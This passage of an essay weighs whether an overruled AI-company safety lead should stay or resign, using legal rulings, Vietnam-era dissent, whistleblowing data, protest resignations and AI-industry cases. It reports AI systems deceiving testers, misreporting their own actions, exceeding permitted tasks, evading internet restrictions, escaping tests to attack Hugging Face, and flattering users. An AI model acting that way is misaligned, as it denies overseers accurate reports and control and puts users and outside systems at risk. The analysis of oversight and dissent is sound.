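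In 2013, Leo Strine, then Delaware's most senior company-law judge, refused to dismiss the claims against the directors. He said that sometimes "running away does not immunize you". If the directors believed that the chairman had stolen the company's assets, they might have breached their duty by simply quitting when they could have made the company sue. This was an oral ruling made before anyone had proved the facts, so it is a warning rather than a firm rule.

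Puda Coal differs from the usual resignation by a safety lead in two ways. The directors gave up legal control over the company by leaving, while a lead normally gives up only a job and the chance to object from inside. The chairman was also accused of theft, which is not comparable to a chief executive launching a model on a disputed but lawful judgement about risk. An employee below the board can generally resign, subject to the contract.

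The cases also protect the company and its shareholders. They don't give the hospital a claim against a safety lead who failed to report the test or left too soon. If the release makes money and nobody traces an attack to the model, the company may have suffered no loss. The law of oversight can therefore require a senior officer to pass on a warning, but it doesn't impose a duty to protect the public.

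The rulings matter most to a safety lead who is also an officer or director and is the only person who knows that the board has received a false account of the tests. That lead should take legal advice before resigning, and should normally give the other directors the correct figures in writing while still in the job. The law may not require this of a more junior lead, but the board would need the same figures from them, and sending a page of test results before leaving takes little effort.

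## What staying and leaving have changed

A safety lead who accepts some responsibility for a release still has to guess whether staying or leaving would do more to limit the damage. People who stay expect to make later decisions safer, and people who resign publicly expect somebody to act on the warning. Past cases offer some evidence about both expectations, but few concern a single release, and nobody knows what would have happened if the person had chosen differently.

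### The doubters on Vietnam

James Thomson worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, while the United States went from a limited role in Vietnam to a full-scale war. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968), he asked what had become of the officials who doubted the policy. Their colleagues had made them feel at home rather than silencing them, a process he called "the domestication of dissenters".

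Thomson's main example was George Ball, the Undersecretary of State. Once Ball began to express doubts, his colleagues encouraged him to act as the in-house devil's advocate, and they occasionally asked him to argue against the war as it escalated. Thomson assumed that Ball felt good because he had fought for what was right, and that the others did because they had given him a full hearing. The escalation continued, from about 23,000 US troops in Vietnam at the end of 1964 to about 385,000 at the end of 1966, a few months after Ball left.

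Thomson had felt the attraction himself. His boss at the White House used to call him his "favorite dove", and Thomson admitted that this gave him a considerable sense of dignity and acceptance.

Hirschman, who discussed Thomson's essay in his book on exit and voice, explained that a dissenter in this position loses power once everyone knows what the dissenter will say and can discount it in advance. A safety lead who objects to every release has the same problem, because the chief executive can predict the objection before seeing any test results.

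Unlike domestication, which affects people who speak up, the effectiveness trap keeps people quiet because they want to save their influence for a later fight. Officials dreaded hearing that they were "beginning to lose" their effectiveness. Thomson noticed that even rich and famous men near the end of their careers kept quiet for fear of losing their connection with power.

The White House also used its doubters to reassure the public, because they understood the critics and could talk to them convincingly. One of Thomson's colleagues, who had serious doubts about the war, spent three-quarters of his working days on public relations. Thomson himself had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title. An AI company has a similar reason to send its most worried employee to meet a journalist who shares those worries.

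Thomson's essay is one insider's recollection of a small group, so it can't show how often dissent fails this way. He also conceded that things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept quiet or left earlier.

Erica Newland regretted staying for a different reason. She was a junior lawyer at the Justice Department in the first Trump administration and thought she could do more good by pushing back from inside. According to Clark, Newland narrowed the president's orders to make them lawful and less destructive. She later concluded that this work had made the ban on travellers from several mostly Muslim countries harder for courts to block, and that she and her colleagues should have withheld their services altogether.

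She may be too hard on herself, because the narrower versions of the ban also spared some people. But added monitoring could have the same effect on a release, since it might stop some attacks and also gives the chief executive something reassuring to tell a regulator who asks about the failed test.

Marginal Revolution's *Should You Resign?* (2026) accepts that people who stay can slow, document and resist bad decisions, but argues that staying gradually wears down their will. Most people are ready to refuse one big betrayal but are less prepared for a long series of small compromises, such as signing a form they shouldn't have or staying silent in a meeting when they should have spoken.

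### Two million internal reports

The best statistics on speaking up inside companies are more encouraging. American law has required public companies to have an internal reporting system since 2002, usually a hotline or web form that employees can use anonymously. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 companies, using data from NAVEX Global, the largest provider of such systems. The data included the type of report, whether managers looked at it, how long the review took and how it ended, but not what the employee had written.

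After adjusting for other measured differences between companies, Stubben and Welch found that those with more internal reports went on to have fewer lawsuits and government fines, and that the amounts involved were smaller. This would be expected if more reports meant that managers were hearing about problems early. Fines and lawsuits should have been more common at these companies if a large number of reports mainly meant that a company had a lot of problems.

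*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), the researchers' summary of an earlier version covering just over 900 companies, reports the size of the effect. It compares companies that differed by one standard deviation in how actively they used the system, roughly the gap between an average company and a fairly active one.

| Period after the reports | Pending lawsuits | Total settlements |
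|---|---|---|
| Next year | 3.9% fewer | 8.9% lower |
| Next three years | 6.9% fewer | 20.4% lower |

These are associations, so the reports may not have caused the difference. Companies that used their systems actively also tended to be more profitable and better governed. A well-run company might get more reports because its staff trust it, and fewer lawsuits because it treats people decently. The statistical adjustments help only with differences the researchers could measure. Lawsuits and fines are also an imperfect measure of harm, particularly when the people harmed never find out what caused it.

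About 55% of the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, 16% business integrity and 12% misuse of company property. Only 8% were about safety at work. *Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing* (Welch and Stubben, 2020) explains that even a vague or secondhand report can be valuable, because it gives managers somewhere to start looking.

This helps to reconcile the study with Thomson's account. A hotline report can tell managers something they didn't know, whereas President Johnson's advisers already knew what Ball thought. An overruled safety lead is in Ball's position on the original test, because the chief executive has already seen it. The study offers more support for staying if the lead keeps finding new things to report, such as attacks the monitoring has missed.

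Managers also have to act on what they hear. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes a laboratory experiment on reporting systems that punished misconduct mildly and hesitantly, as they usually do in practice. It warns that such systems can give the false impression that a company is obeying the rules. A dissent procedure that never leads to a change could falsely reassure a board in the same way.

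### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes described what it had done inaccurately. It also tended to go beyond its permitted task without checking first.

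Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said safety and alignment involve a trade-off. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and telling users what it had done. OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

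OpenAI's cancellation of the GPT-6.1 Astra debut is good evidence that internal testing can stop a launch. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that researchers had flagged the model's behaviour during testing. But nobody has said publicly that leadership first overruled the researchers, or that they had to fight for the decision. The safety staff may simply have given advice that the company took.

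OpenAI had other reasons to be careful that week. Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop the company from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI. OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions on 20 September. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* says the agent ran on a different model. The incident therefore wasn't a test result for GPT-6.1 Astra, but it still made a risky launch harder to defend.

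Customers would also have noticed the fault. People who pay for a model to do their work don't want it to exceed its instructions and then misreport what it did. In the invented case, the weak safeguards mostly endanger outsiders, and customers who want help with a cyberattack would prefer them weak. A chief executive who delays a release to fix a fault that bothers customers might not delay one to fix weak safeguards.

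### The *Pacing the Frontier* letter

More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. They asked for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training "partly in response" to the letter.

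The evidence probably supports nothing stronger than "partly". The companies took these steps while investigating models that had broken out of tests and into real computer systems. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the same month as the letter, so we can't use the timing to separate the effects of the two events. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reports that both companies said they were using their pauses in evaluations to add monitoring and other protections.

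The pauses also had limits. By 28 August, OpenAI had begun training a model it called significantly more powerful than Astra. In September, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, both called for a slower pace. The letter may have made that easier, since it showed each of them that many of his staff agreed. But the letter did not commit either company to delay a particular model.

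Like any joint objection, such a letter is hard to dismiss as one person's grievance. But its request has to be general enough for every signer to accept. A chief executive can agree with a letter about the pace of the whole industry and still release a new model the next week.

### Resigning from government

In their 1975 book *Resignation in Protest*, Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck found that most senior American officials who resigned left without public protest, while British ministers were far more likely to explain their disagreement openly.

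A British minister who resigns usually keeps a seat in Parliament, can explain the decision there, and may return to government later. An American cabinet member loses both the job and the platform. Thomson argued that American officials during the Vietnam War found it easier to justify staying because they had no seat in a legislature to go back to. Safety leads are more like the American officials, because they have to find their own audience when they leave.

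Public resignations became easy to find during the first Trump administration. Clark identified 55 full-time and 87 part-time officials who indicated they were leaving over something the president or his administration had said or done. The full-time officials were 21 civil servants, 7 Obama appointees and 27 Trump appointees. Most of the part-time officials sat on advisory boards, so they had less to lose.

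The officials gave different reasons for resigning. David Rank, the senior diplomat at the embassy in Beijing, resigned because he would have had to tell the Chinese government that the United States was leaving the Paris climate agreement. A spokesman for the immigration service quit because he didn't want to keep representing an agency whose public statements he knew were false. Others said they could no longer achieve anything. But Clark thinks that most of them mainly wanted to dissociate themselves from the administration, and that they often hadn't been involved in the policy they objected to.

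Many of these resignations didn't change the policy they opposed. The United States still left the Paris agreement, and Elizabeth Wilmshurst's resignation over Iraq didn't stop the invasion. Six of the 20 members of the president's advisory council on HIV/AIDS resigned together in June 2017. Six months later Trump dismissed all the remaining members, so staying didn't preserve their influence either.

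Not all of these should count as failures, though, because someone who resigns to avoid doing a particular thing succeeds by not doing it. Rank didn't deliver the notice, and the spokesman stopped speaking for the agency.

*Public servants with nearly 450 years of experience have resigned in protest*, an analysis by the Washington watchdog group CREW, counted 72 more officials who resigned in protest in the early months of Trump's second term. CREW included only people who said they had been asked to do something illegal or contrary to their oath. It says resignations in protest on this scale have no known precedent, but Clark knew of no full list for earlier administrations, so there is little to compare them with.

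One of CREW's cases shows how a government can get around resignations. In February 2025, the Justice Department ordered Danielle Sassoon, the acting head of the federal prosecutor's office in Manhattan, to drop corruption charges against New York's mayor, Eric Adams. She resigned, and at least six other prosecutors followed. The department eventually found lawyers who would sign the request to dismiss the charges. The judge ended the case but barred the government from bringing the charges back, because that option would have given it leverage over the mayor. The resignations had drawn attention to this danger, although the judge might have seen it anyway.

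### Threatening to resign together

Clark found the strongest effects when a group of powerful officials had threatened to resign but hadn't yet done so. Her main example from before Trump's presidency is a March 2004 dispute over a secret surveillance programme that President George W. Bush had started after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Justice Department had concluded that part of the programme was illegal.

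The programme needed regular renewal, and Attorney General John Ashcroft normally certified that it was lawful. When Ashcroft was seriously ill in hospital, his deputy, James Comey, refused to sign in his place. Two of President Bush's aides went to the hospital to ask Ashcroft, who also refused. On 11 March Bush renewed the programme without the Justice Department's signature.

Comey prepared to resign, as did Robert Mueller, the FBI director, and several other senior officials. Bush talked to Comey and Mueller the next day, saw how serious they were and agreed to change the programme. The government stopped the part the lawyers objected to most, the bulk collection of data about people's internet communications. The threat interrupted this collection only until July, when the government resumed it on a new legal basis, with permission from a secret court.

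The refusal to sign had not stopped Bush, who found a way to proceed without the signature. Losing the leaders of the Justice Department and the FBI in one week, eight months before an election, would have been much harder to deal with. He could not have quickly replaced people with their experience, and the public would have learned from their departure that something was badly wrong with a programme he wanted to keep secret.

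An earlier resignation probably helped them. In October 1973, Attorney General Elliot Richardson and his deputy left office because they would not dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating President Nixon. The next official in line dismissed Cox that evening. But the public reaction forced Nixon to accept another special prosecutor within two weeks, and Nixon resigned the following August. In his memoir *Decision Points* (2010), Bush wrote that he thought of the events of 1973 when he realised how many people might leave.

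A resignation can therefore make a later threat believable. Richardson also had Congress, the courts and an attentive press to respond to his departure. Marginal Revolution compares his resignation to lighting a beacon and asks who would answer one today. The same question applies to a safety lead, whose resignation might reach many readers but nobody with the power to delay the release.

Officials used the same tactic in January 2021. Trump planned to replace Jeffrey Rosen, the acting Attorney General, and use the Justice Department to overturn the election Trump had lost. The department's political appointees threatened to resign together, and Trump gave up the plan. As in 2004, the officials acted while the president could still change his mind without publicly admitting a failure.

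### Google and Project Maven

In 2017, the US Defense Department started Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video. Google supplied some of the technology. When its employees found out, nearly 4,000 of them signed a letter asking the company to withdraw and to promise never to build "warfare technology", and about a dozen resigned.

Google announced in June 2018 that it would not renew the contract, which ran until the following year. It also published AI principles, pledging not to develop AI for weapons. The employees had got most of what they asked for. Google was competing with other companies for a small number of AI experts, and if enough of them refused to work there, it could lose far more than the contract was worth.

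The dozen resignations probably made the petition more convincing, because they suggested that some of the other signatories might leave too. It is hard to say how much they added, since the petition had already shown managers how many people objected and newspapers were covering the dispute.

Other companies took over Google's work on Project Maven, so the protest mostly changed who did the work. That could satisfy people who mainly wanted to keep their own work out of weapons, but not those who wanted to stop the military from using AI in this way.

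Even inside Google, the victory was temporary. The company dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025, a little under seven years after making it. It said that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. Google had also become less tolerant of protest by then. In 2024 it fired about 50 workers after sit-ins against a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government.

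Google's employees persuaded their managers to make a promise, but the managers kept the power to withdraw it and later did. A safety lead who wins a concession should expect management to withdraw it eventually too.

### Daniel Kokotajlo and the exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level ability. OpenAI asked him to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and the company's documents allowed it to cancel shares that departing employees had already earned if they didn't sign. He refused, although he believed this would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth.

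The news site Vox reported the terms in May, a few days after Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever announced that they were leaving. Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the clause, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. Vox then published documents that senior executives had signed. Within about a week, OpenAI released most former employees from the promise not to criticise it. It also told former employees that it would not cancel their shares, and Kokotajlo kept his.

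This is the clearest case of one person changing something at an AI company by leaving. The change also let former staff who had signed the agreement speak. Kokotajlo and twelve others published the *Right to Warn* letter a few weeks later, and some of its proposals have since become law in California.

He deserves only part of the credit. Other former employees gave Vox information, and the departures of Leike and Sutskever had already led reporters to ask why safety staff were leaving. Lawmakers in California had their own reasons for protecting whistleblowers. And OpenAI could satisfy its critics by changing the agreement, without delaying a model or losing customers.

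Kokotajlo achieved much less on the issue he had left over. His refusal didn't visibly make OpenAI more cautious, and two years later its executives put the release schedule ahead of employees' warnings about monitoring. His later work may matter more. He helped write *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI development could go badly wrong, which reached a large audience, including US Vice President JD Vance. A serving employee would have found it difficult to publish such a scenario.

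### Jacob Coxon left and Evan Hubinger stayed

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026, after three years there and at OpenAI. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, rather than as a safety lead, and he objected to the race between the companies rather than to a particular release. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that he thought their safety work was real but inadequate for the pressure they were under, and that private companies shouldn't be making such decisions alone.

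Nolan quotes him as saying that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff did understand the danger but felt they had to get there first because nobody else would be as responsible. He urged researchers at both companies to consider whether to keep working because "it's happening anyway" or to demand different conditions.

His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani. That is a far larger audience than most safety researchers ever have, and it is the clearest result of his resignation.

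Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was "correct". He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and wasn't clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, another team leader at the company, made similar points in a personal capacity, and both stayed at Anthropic.

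Coxon's departure seems to have prompted these statements, since both men were answering him. Exit strengthened voice here, as Hirschman thought it had in East Germany. Coxon got people's attention, and colleagues who still had access to Anthropic's research then confirmed part of what he had said. Readers who might have dismissed a former employee as bitter had less reason to dismiss the person in charge of the work.

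Hubinger's reply also weakens one argument for resigning, at least at Anthropic, because he could say that the company lacked a plan for its most important problem without leaving first. But a company may tolerate general candour about the future more easily than a statement that it shouldn't have released a product last week. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired that autumn had been in a dispute about specific information and specific outsiders.

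Hubinger openly gives a one-in-ten chance of extinction, and Anthropic employs him and carries on building. Thomson might have seen him as the company's favourite dove, a dissenter it tolerates without changing course. A kinder explanation is that alignment research needs people who take the danger seriously, and Hubinger can do more of it at Anthropic than anywhere else. To judge between these explanations, outsiders would need to know whether his warnings ever change what the company does, which they can't learn from his posts.

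Coxon's resignation may have affected the timing or wording of the calls for a slower pace that Altman and Amodei made within days, but he would have had a hard time doing more than that alone. Nolan reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had already published a post supporting voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for all companies. The July letter and the Hugging Face attack came earlier still. Anthropic could also hire another pretraining researcher, and what Coxon wanted would have required several rival companies to change course.

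### What the successful cases had in common

The table compares the main cases by the pressure on the decision-maker, the people involved and the timing.

| Case | Pressure on the decision-maker | Who acted, and how replaceable they were | Timing | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball on Vietnam | Argument only | One senior official, whom others could outvote | As the war escalated | The war grew |
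| Justice Department, 2004 | Sudden loss of top officials in an election year | Several people, very hard to replace | A day after the renewal | Bush changed the programme |
| Project Maven, 2018 | Loss of scarce engineers, bad publicity | Nearly 4,000 signatories and about 12 resignations | Before the contract came up for renewal | Google withdrew, then dropped its weapons pledge in 2025 |
| Kokotajlo, 2024 | Embarrassing documents | One person who had already left | After the terms were in force | OpenAI gave up the terms |
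| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | Open disagreement among staff | More than 1,300 employees, hard to replace together | Before any one decision | Some pauses, which had other causes too |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Failed tests, legal and political scrutiny | Safety researchers, number unknown | Before release | OpenAI shelved the model |
| Coxon, 2026 | Bad publicity | One replaceable researcher | During the race he opposed | A huge audience, and public agreement from colleagues |

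Decision-makers gave way most clearly when they risked losing people they couldn't easily replace and still had time to change course. The Justice Department officials in 2004 are the best example, and Google's engineers had some of the same advantages. A chief executive can also back down privately if staff threaten to resign before a launch, but would have to reverse the decision publicly if they resigned afterwards.

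Acting as a group helped, but mainly when its members controlled something the organisation needed. The HIV/AIDS council members who resigned together had little leverage because Trump could do without them. If a safety lead and the only two engineers who understand the monitoring decline to certify a release, they have more leverage than 200 colleagues from other departments who sign a petition.

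Kokotajlo doesn't fit this pattern. He acted alone, he had already left, and OpenAI didn't need him. He succeeded because he exposed something specific that the company found hard to defend and easy to fix. The size of the request therefore matters as much as the pressure behind it. The lead in the invented case wants a six-week delay, which is a bigger request than rewriting a contract but a far smaller one than ending a race between companies.

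Seven cases are too few to prove any of this, particularly since several things changed at once in most of them. The Justice Department officials also believed the law supported them. A lead arguing about acceptable risk would find it harder to persuade colleagues to resign.

### The outcomes nobody hears about

All these cases come from the public record, which is a poor sample of what happens when organisations overrule people. People who resign publicly intend it to be noticed. If a safety lead stays and quietly persuades the chief executive to tighten the monitoring, the company has little reason to announce it, and the lead has good reason not to publicise it. If the lead stays and achieves nothing, that is unlikely to become public either.

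Suppose companies overrule 100 safety leads. Twenty resign publicly and 80 stay, and one in ten of each group later gets the safeguards improved. That makes 2 successes from leaving and 8 from staying. If both successes from leaving become public but only 1 of the 8 from staying does, leaving will seem to have worked twice as often, although a lead had the same chance either way.

The failures create the opposite bias. The public would also know about 18 resignations that changed nothing but hardly any of the 72 leads who stayed and failed, so someone who noticed mainly the failures could easily conclude that resigning is useless.

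Quiet resignations are missing as well. Clark searched lists of departures, news reports and social media for people who had indicated why they left, so she could not find those who gave no reason. CREW says its 72 officials may be only a fraction of the people the administration pushed out. When someone leaves an AI company over a release but tells friends they wanted a change, their departure looks like an ordinary job change.

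A disaster can make internal objections public. People know about the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch because the shuttle broke apart, and after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, newspapers reported warnings that the company's executives had set aside. When a launch goes well, there is no investigation to uncover the objections to it. The best-known objectors are therefore mostly people whom events proved right, and a lead who compares themselves with Roger Boisjoly, one of the Challenger engineers, is leaving out everyone who was just as worried and turned out to be wrong.

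A successful threat to resign can stay hidden for years. Most people learned how close the Justice Department had come to mass resignations only when Comey described it to the Senate in 2007. If he had kept quiet, the episode might have looked like a routine change to a secret programme, and the best evidence that threatening to resign together can work would be missing.

AI companies could fill some of these gaps without revealing anything confidential. Each year they could publish how many times leadership had overruled a recommendation from safety staff, how often it later changed its mind, and how many of the people who made those recommendations still worked there. Stubben and Welch could study internal reporting only because one supplier held comparable records from more than 1,000 companies, and nobody has such records for overruled safety advice.

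## How much weight the objection deserves, and how to choose in a given case

Without records of how often overruled safety advice turns out to be right, a safety lead has to consider who rejected an objection, and why, when deciding how much to trust it.

The rejection of an objection is evidence about the risk only if somebody examined it. If competent reviewers studied the failed test and interpreted it differently, the lead should probably worry less. But if the chief executive accepted the result and launched for other reasons, or never replied, the lead has learned nothing new about attacks.

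### Disagreement between equals

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) calls two people "epistemic peers" on a question if they are equally well placed to answer it. In the best-known example, by the philosopher David Christensen, friends are splitting a restaurant bill. One works out in his head that each person owes $43, but another, who is just as good at arithmetic, gets $45. Christensen thinks the first friend should now be about equally confident in the two answers.

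This is the equal weight view, on which peers who disagree should average their levels of confidence. Someone who is 70% sure of a claim and a peer who is 30% sure should both move to 50%. The view doesn't imply that the friends should believe everybody owes $44.

The view also limits the reasons for dismissing a peer. Christensen could discount his friend's answer if she had drunk too much wine, but not just because it differs from his. Similarly, a safety lead may discount the reviewers' estimate if they never opened the test logs, but not on the grounds that it is too low, since that assumes what is in dispute.

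Some philosophers think people can reasonably stand firm. Peter van Inwagen argued that someone may have an insight they can't put into words. A tester who has spent weeks with a model might well feel they have one, but the other side may have such insights too. Jennifer Lackey pointed out that nobody should become less sure that 2 + 2 = 4 because a colleague denies it. When a belief is that well supported, it is more likely that something has gone wrong with the colleague than that the belief is false.

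Thomas Kelly objected that equal weighting ignores the original evidence. In his example, the evidence supports only 30% confidence in a claim, but two people misread it and arrive at 70% and 90%. Averaging their estimates to 80% doesn't correct their mistake. Justin's *More Hope for Conciliationism* still defends moving towards a peer's view, while acknowledging that critics already consider that position defeated.

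A lead can take something from both sides of this debate. Counting 8 failures in 100 attempts takes little judgment, so an executive's denial should barely change the lead's mind. The chance that those failures will lead to a serious attack is much more of a guess, and there a well-informed colleague's doubts should matter a lot.

Disagreement can also show people where to look for a mistake. The friends in the restaurant can check their sums with a calculator. If the lead puts the chance of serious harm at 10% and the reviewers put it at 2%, they should find out why their estimates differ. Perhaps the reviewers think ordinary attackers will get past the safeguards only a fifth as often as expert testers do. The company could investigate that in a few days by recruiting less skilled testers. If there is no time to check, they can fall back on averaging the two estimates.

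People can suspend judgement about a risk, but they still have to do something in the meantime. The encyclopedia gives the example of a doctor who can't tell whether surgery or medication is better. While she thinks, the patient stays on medication. Similarly, if the argument over a release ends in a tie, a company that launches on the planned date unless somebody stops it will release the model, while one that requires approval first will wait.

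### What makes the two sides unequal

Two people are rarely equally well placed to judge a question, because they differ in ability, evidence, background knowledge, bias and time spent on it. Often neither can tell who is better placed overall, and the encyclopedia suggests treating such cases like disagreements between peers.

The lead usually knows more about the tests than the chief executive does. A summary might list 8 successful attempts, while the lead remembers that 3 took a tester ten minutes and the other 5 took days. The chief executive may know more about other evidence, such as what attackers did with earlier models that had similar results, or how many of the harms the lead warned about in the past never happened.

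Their jobs also bias their judgement in opposite directions. People will blame a safety lead for an attack but seldom for a delay whose harm nobody can see, so the lead has a reason to err towards alarm. The chief executive loses money and customers by waiting. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes David Robinson, who had just left OpenAI, as saying that the company's approach to safety starts with "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise. There is no reason to think that the two biases are equally strong.

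NASA's estimates before the Challenger accident show how far apart such people can be. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the accident commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. It eventually lost two in 135 flights, which is much closer to the engineers' estimate.

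When estimates are this far apart, asking how each side got its number is more useful than averaging them. Averaging would have worked badly here, partly because different methods give very different results. The ordinary average of the two figures is about 1 in 200, while the geometric mean of the odds, which some forecasters prefer, is roughly 1 in 3,000. Feynman couldn't find a sound basis for the managers' figure. They refused to calculate the risk from the history of rocket failures, but then cited NASA's history of success.

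People close to the work weren't always pessimistic, though. For the shuttle's main engines, engineers at the manufacturer estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, engineers at the NASA centre overseeing them estimated 1 in 300, and an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. The manufacturer's engineers knew the engines best, but because they had built them, they also had a reason to think well of them.

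A track record would settle some of this. The encyclopedia describes two students who know that when their homework answers have differed, each has been right 40% of the time and both have been wrong the other 20%. A safety lead and a chief executive have no such clear record, because serious attacks are rare. If each release carried a 10% risk of serious harm, there would still be a 12% chance that 20 releases in a row caused none. At a 2% risk, the chance would be 67%. Twenty releases without serious harm would therefore favour the lower estimate, but few companies could wait that long. They could learn faster by recording smaller predictions, such as how many misuse attempts the monitors will catch in the first month.

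A board that can't follow the technical argument can still look for signs of who is more reliable. The philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, the agreement of other experts, assessments of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their past record. The board should be careful in counting agreement, because opinions may count for more when people reach them independently, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Three executives who have all read the same two-page summary add little to what one of them could say.

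### The unilateralist's curse

A lead who still thinks the release is dangerous after all this has to decide whether to act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a problem that arises when any member of a group can take a step that affects everybody. Each person takes the step if they think it would do more good than harm, so the person with the most favourable estimate decides for everyone. The group will take such steps too often, even if all its members mean well and their errors are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic.

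In their model, each person's estimate equals the true value of the step plus a random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, one person would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is about 50% with four people and about 58% with five. One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same, and the rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

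Conversely, if any member of a group can spoil a project, the most pessimistic member decides, and the group will abandon too many good projects.

For a safety lead, this objection counts mainly against leaking and covert obstruction, which let one worried employee overrule everybody else. Escalation and recorded dissent give other people more information and leave the decision with them. Resigning, or refusing a task that a deputy could do, also leaves the decision with others. Refusing to sign gives the lead a veto only if nobody else can sign.

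Reporting the release to a regulator falls in between, because the regulator decides what to do about it.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. People can share their evidence before acting, or demand a stronger case than they would if nobody else could act. In one version of the model, someone who is one of four people able to act should do so only if their estimate of the action's value is at least one standard deviation above zero. People can also accept a decision made by a vote or an existing authority while continuing to disagree with it, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". O'Connor and Scolese did something close to this over STS-121.

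Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to existing institutions may mean deferring to biased ones. They also acknowledge that their advice might have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of American decision-making on Vietnam, since most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* treats the many past dissenters whom people now admire as a reason to reject their conclusion. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that acting alone may have done good in the past because other pressures made people too obedient.

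Those other pressures are strong at an AI company. Colleagues who have seen the same test may be silent because they think the release is safe, or because they would lose a visa or millions of dollars in shares if they spoke up. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out that people who know about the problem can allow for it. A lead can do so by asking colleagues privately what they think, rather than assuming that their silence means they support the release.

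A chief executive can be a unilateralist too. If five companies could each release an equally dangerous model, the one with the most optimistic view of the risk would probably release first. Bostrom and colleagues use a similar example, in which nineteen countries decide against cooling the planet with chemicals and the twentieth goes ahead. They also ask whether a vote on such a decision should include everyone it affects. A chief executive who tells the lead to respect the company's judgement should be ready to say what other companies and the public would think of the release.

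### Google's Bard

Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023, less than four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Shortly before the launch, Google asked employees to test Bard, and one called it "a pathological liar", according to a Bloomberg investigation carried by Insurance Journal as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say*.

In February, a Google employee wrote to an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." PC Gamer's *Google employees reportedly begged it not to release 'pathological liar' AI chatbot* says that 7,000 employees viewed the message, and Digital Trends says that scores of them agreed with it. Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, then reportedly overruled her own team's risk evaluation, which had found that Bard could cause harm and wasn't ready. According to 9to5Google, Gennai said the decision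 wasn't solely hers, and Google said it was continuing to invest in the teams that apply its AI principles.

Bard's release is evidence that a company can overrule a formal evaluation with a clear conclusion when it feels threatened. Google had reportedly declared a "code red" over ChatGPT and told ethics staff not to get in the way of its AI products. Gennai's part in the decision also shows that a safety team's own head may overrule it.

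It is less clear who was right. The testers were right that Bard made things up, and Google warned users that it might be inaccurate. But SiliconANGLE (2023) pointed out that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing chatbot also stated falsehoods confidently. Google could have accepted every example the testers gave and still thought a flawed chatbot with a warning was acceptable. Any harm from Bard's bad advice would have been spread across private conversations, where nobody was likely to count it.

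### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most people then used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and also encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company's checks did not prevent this.

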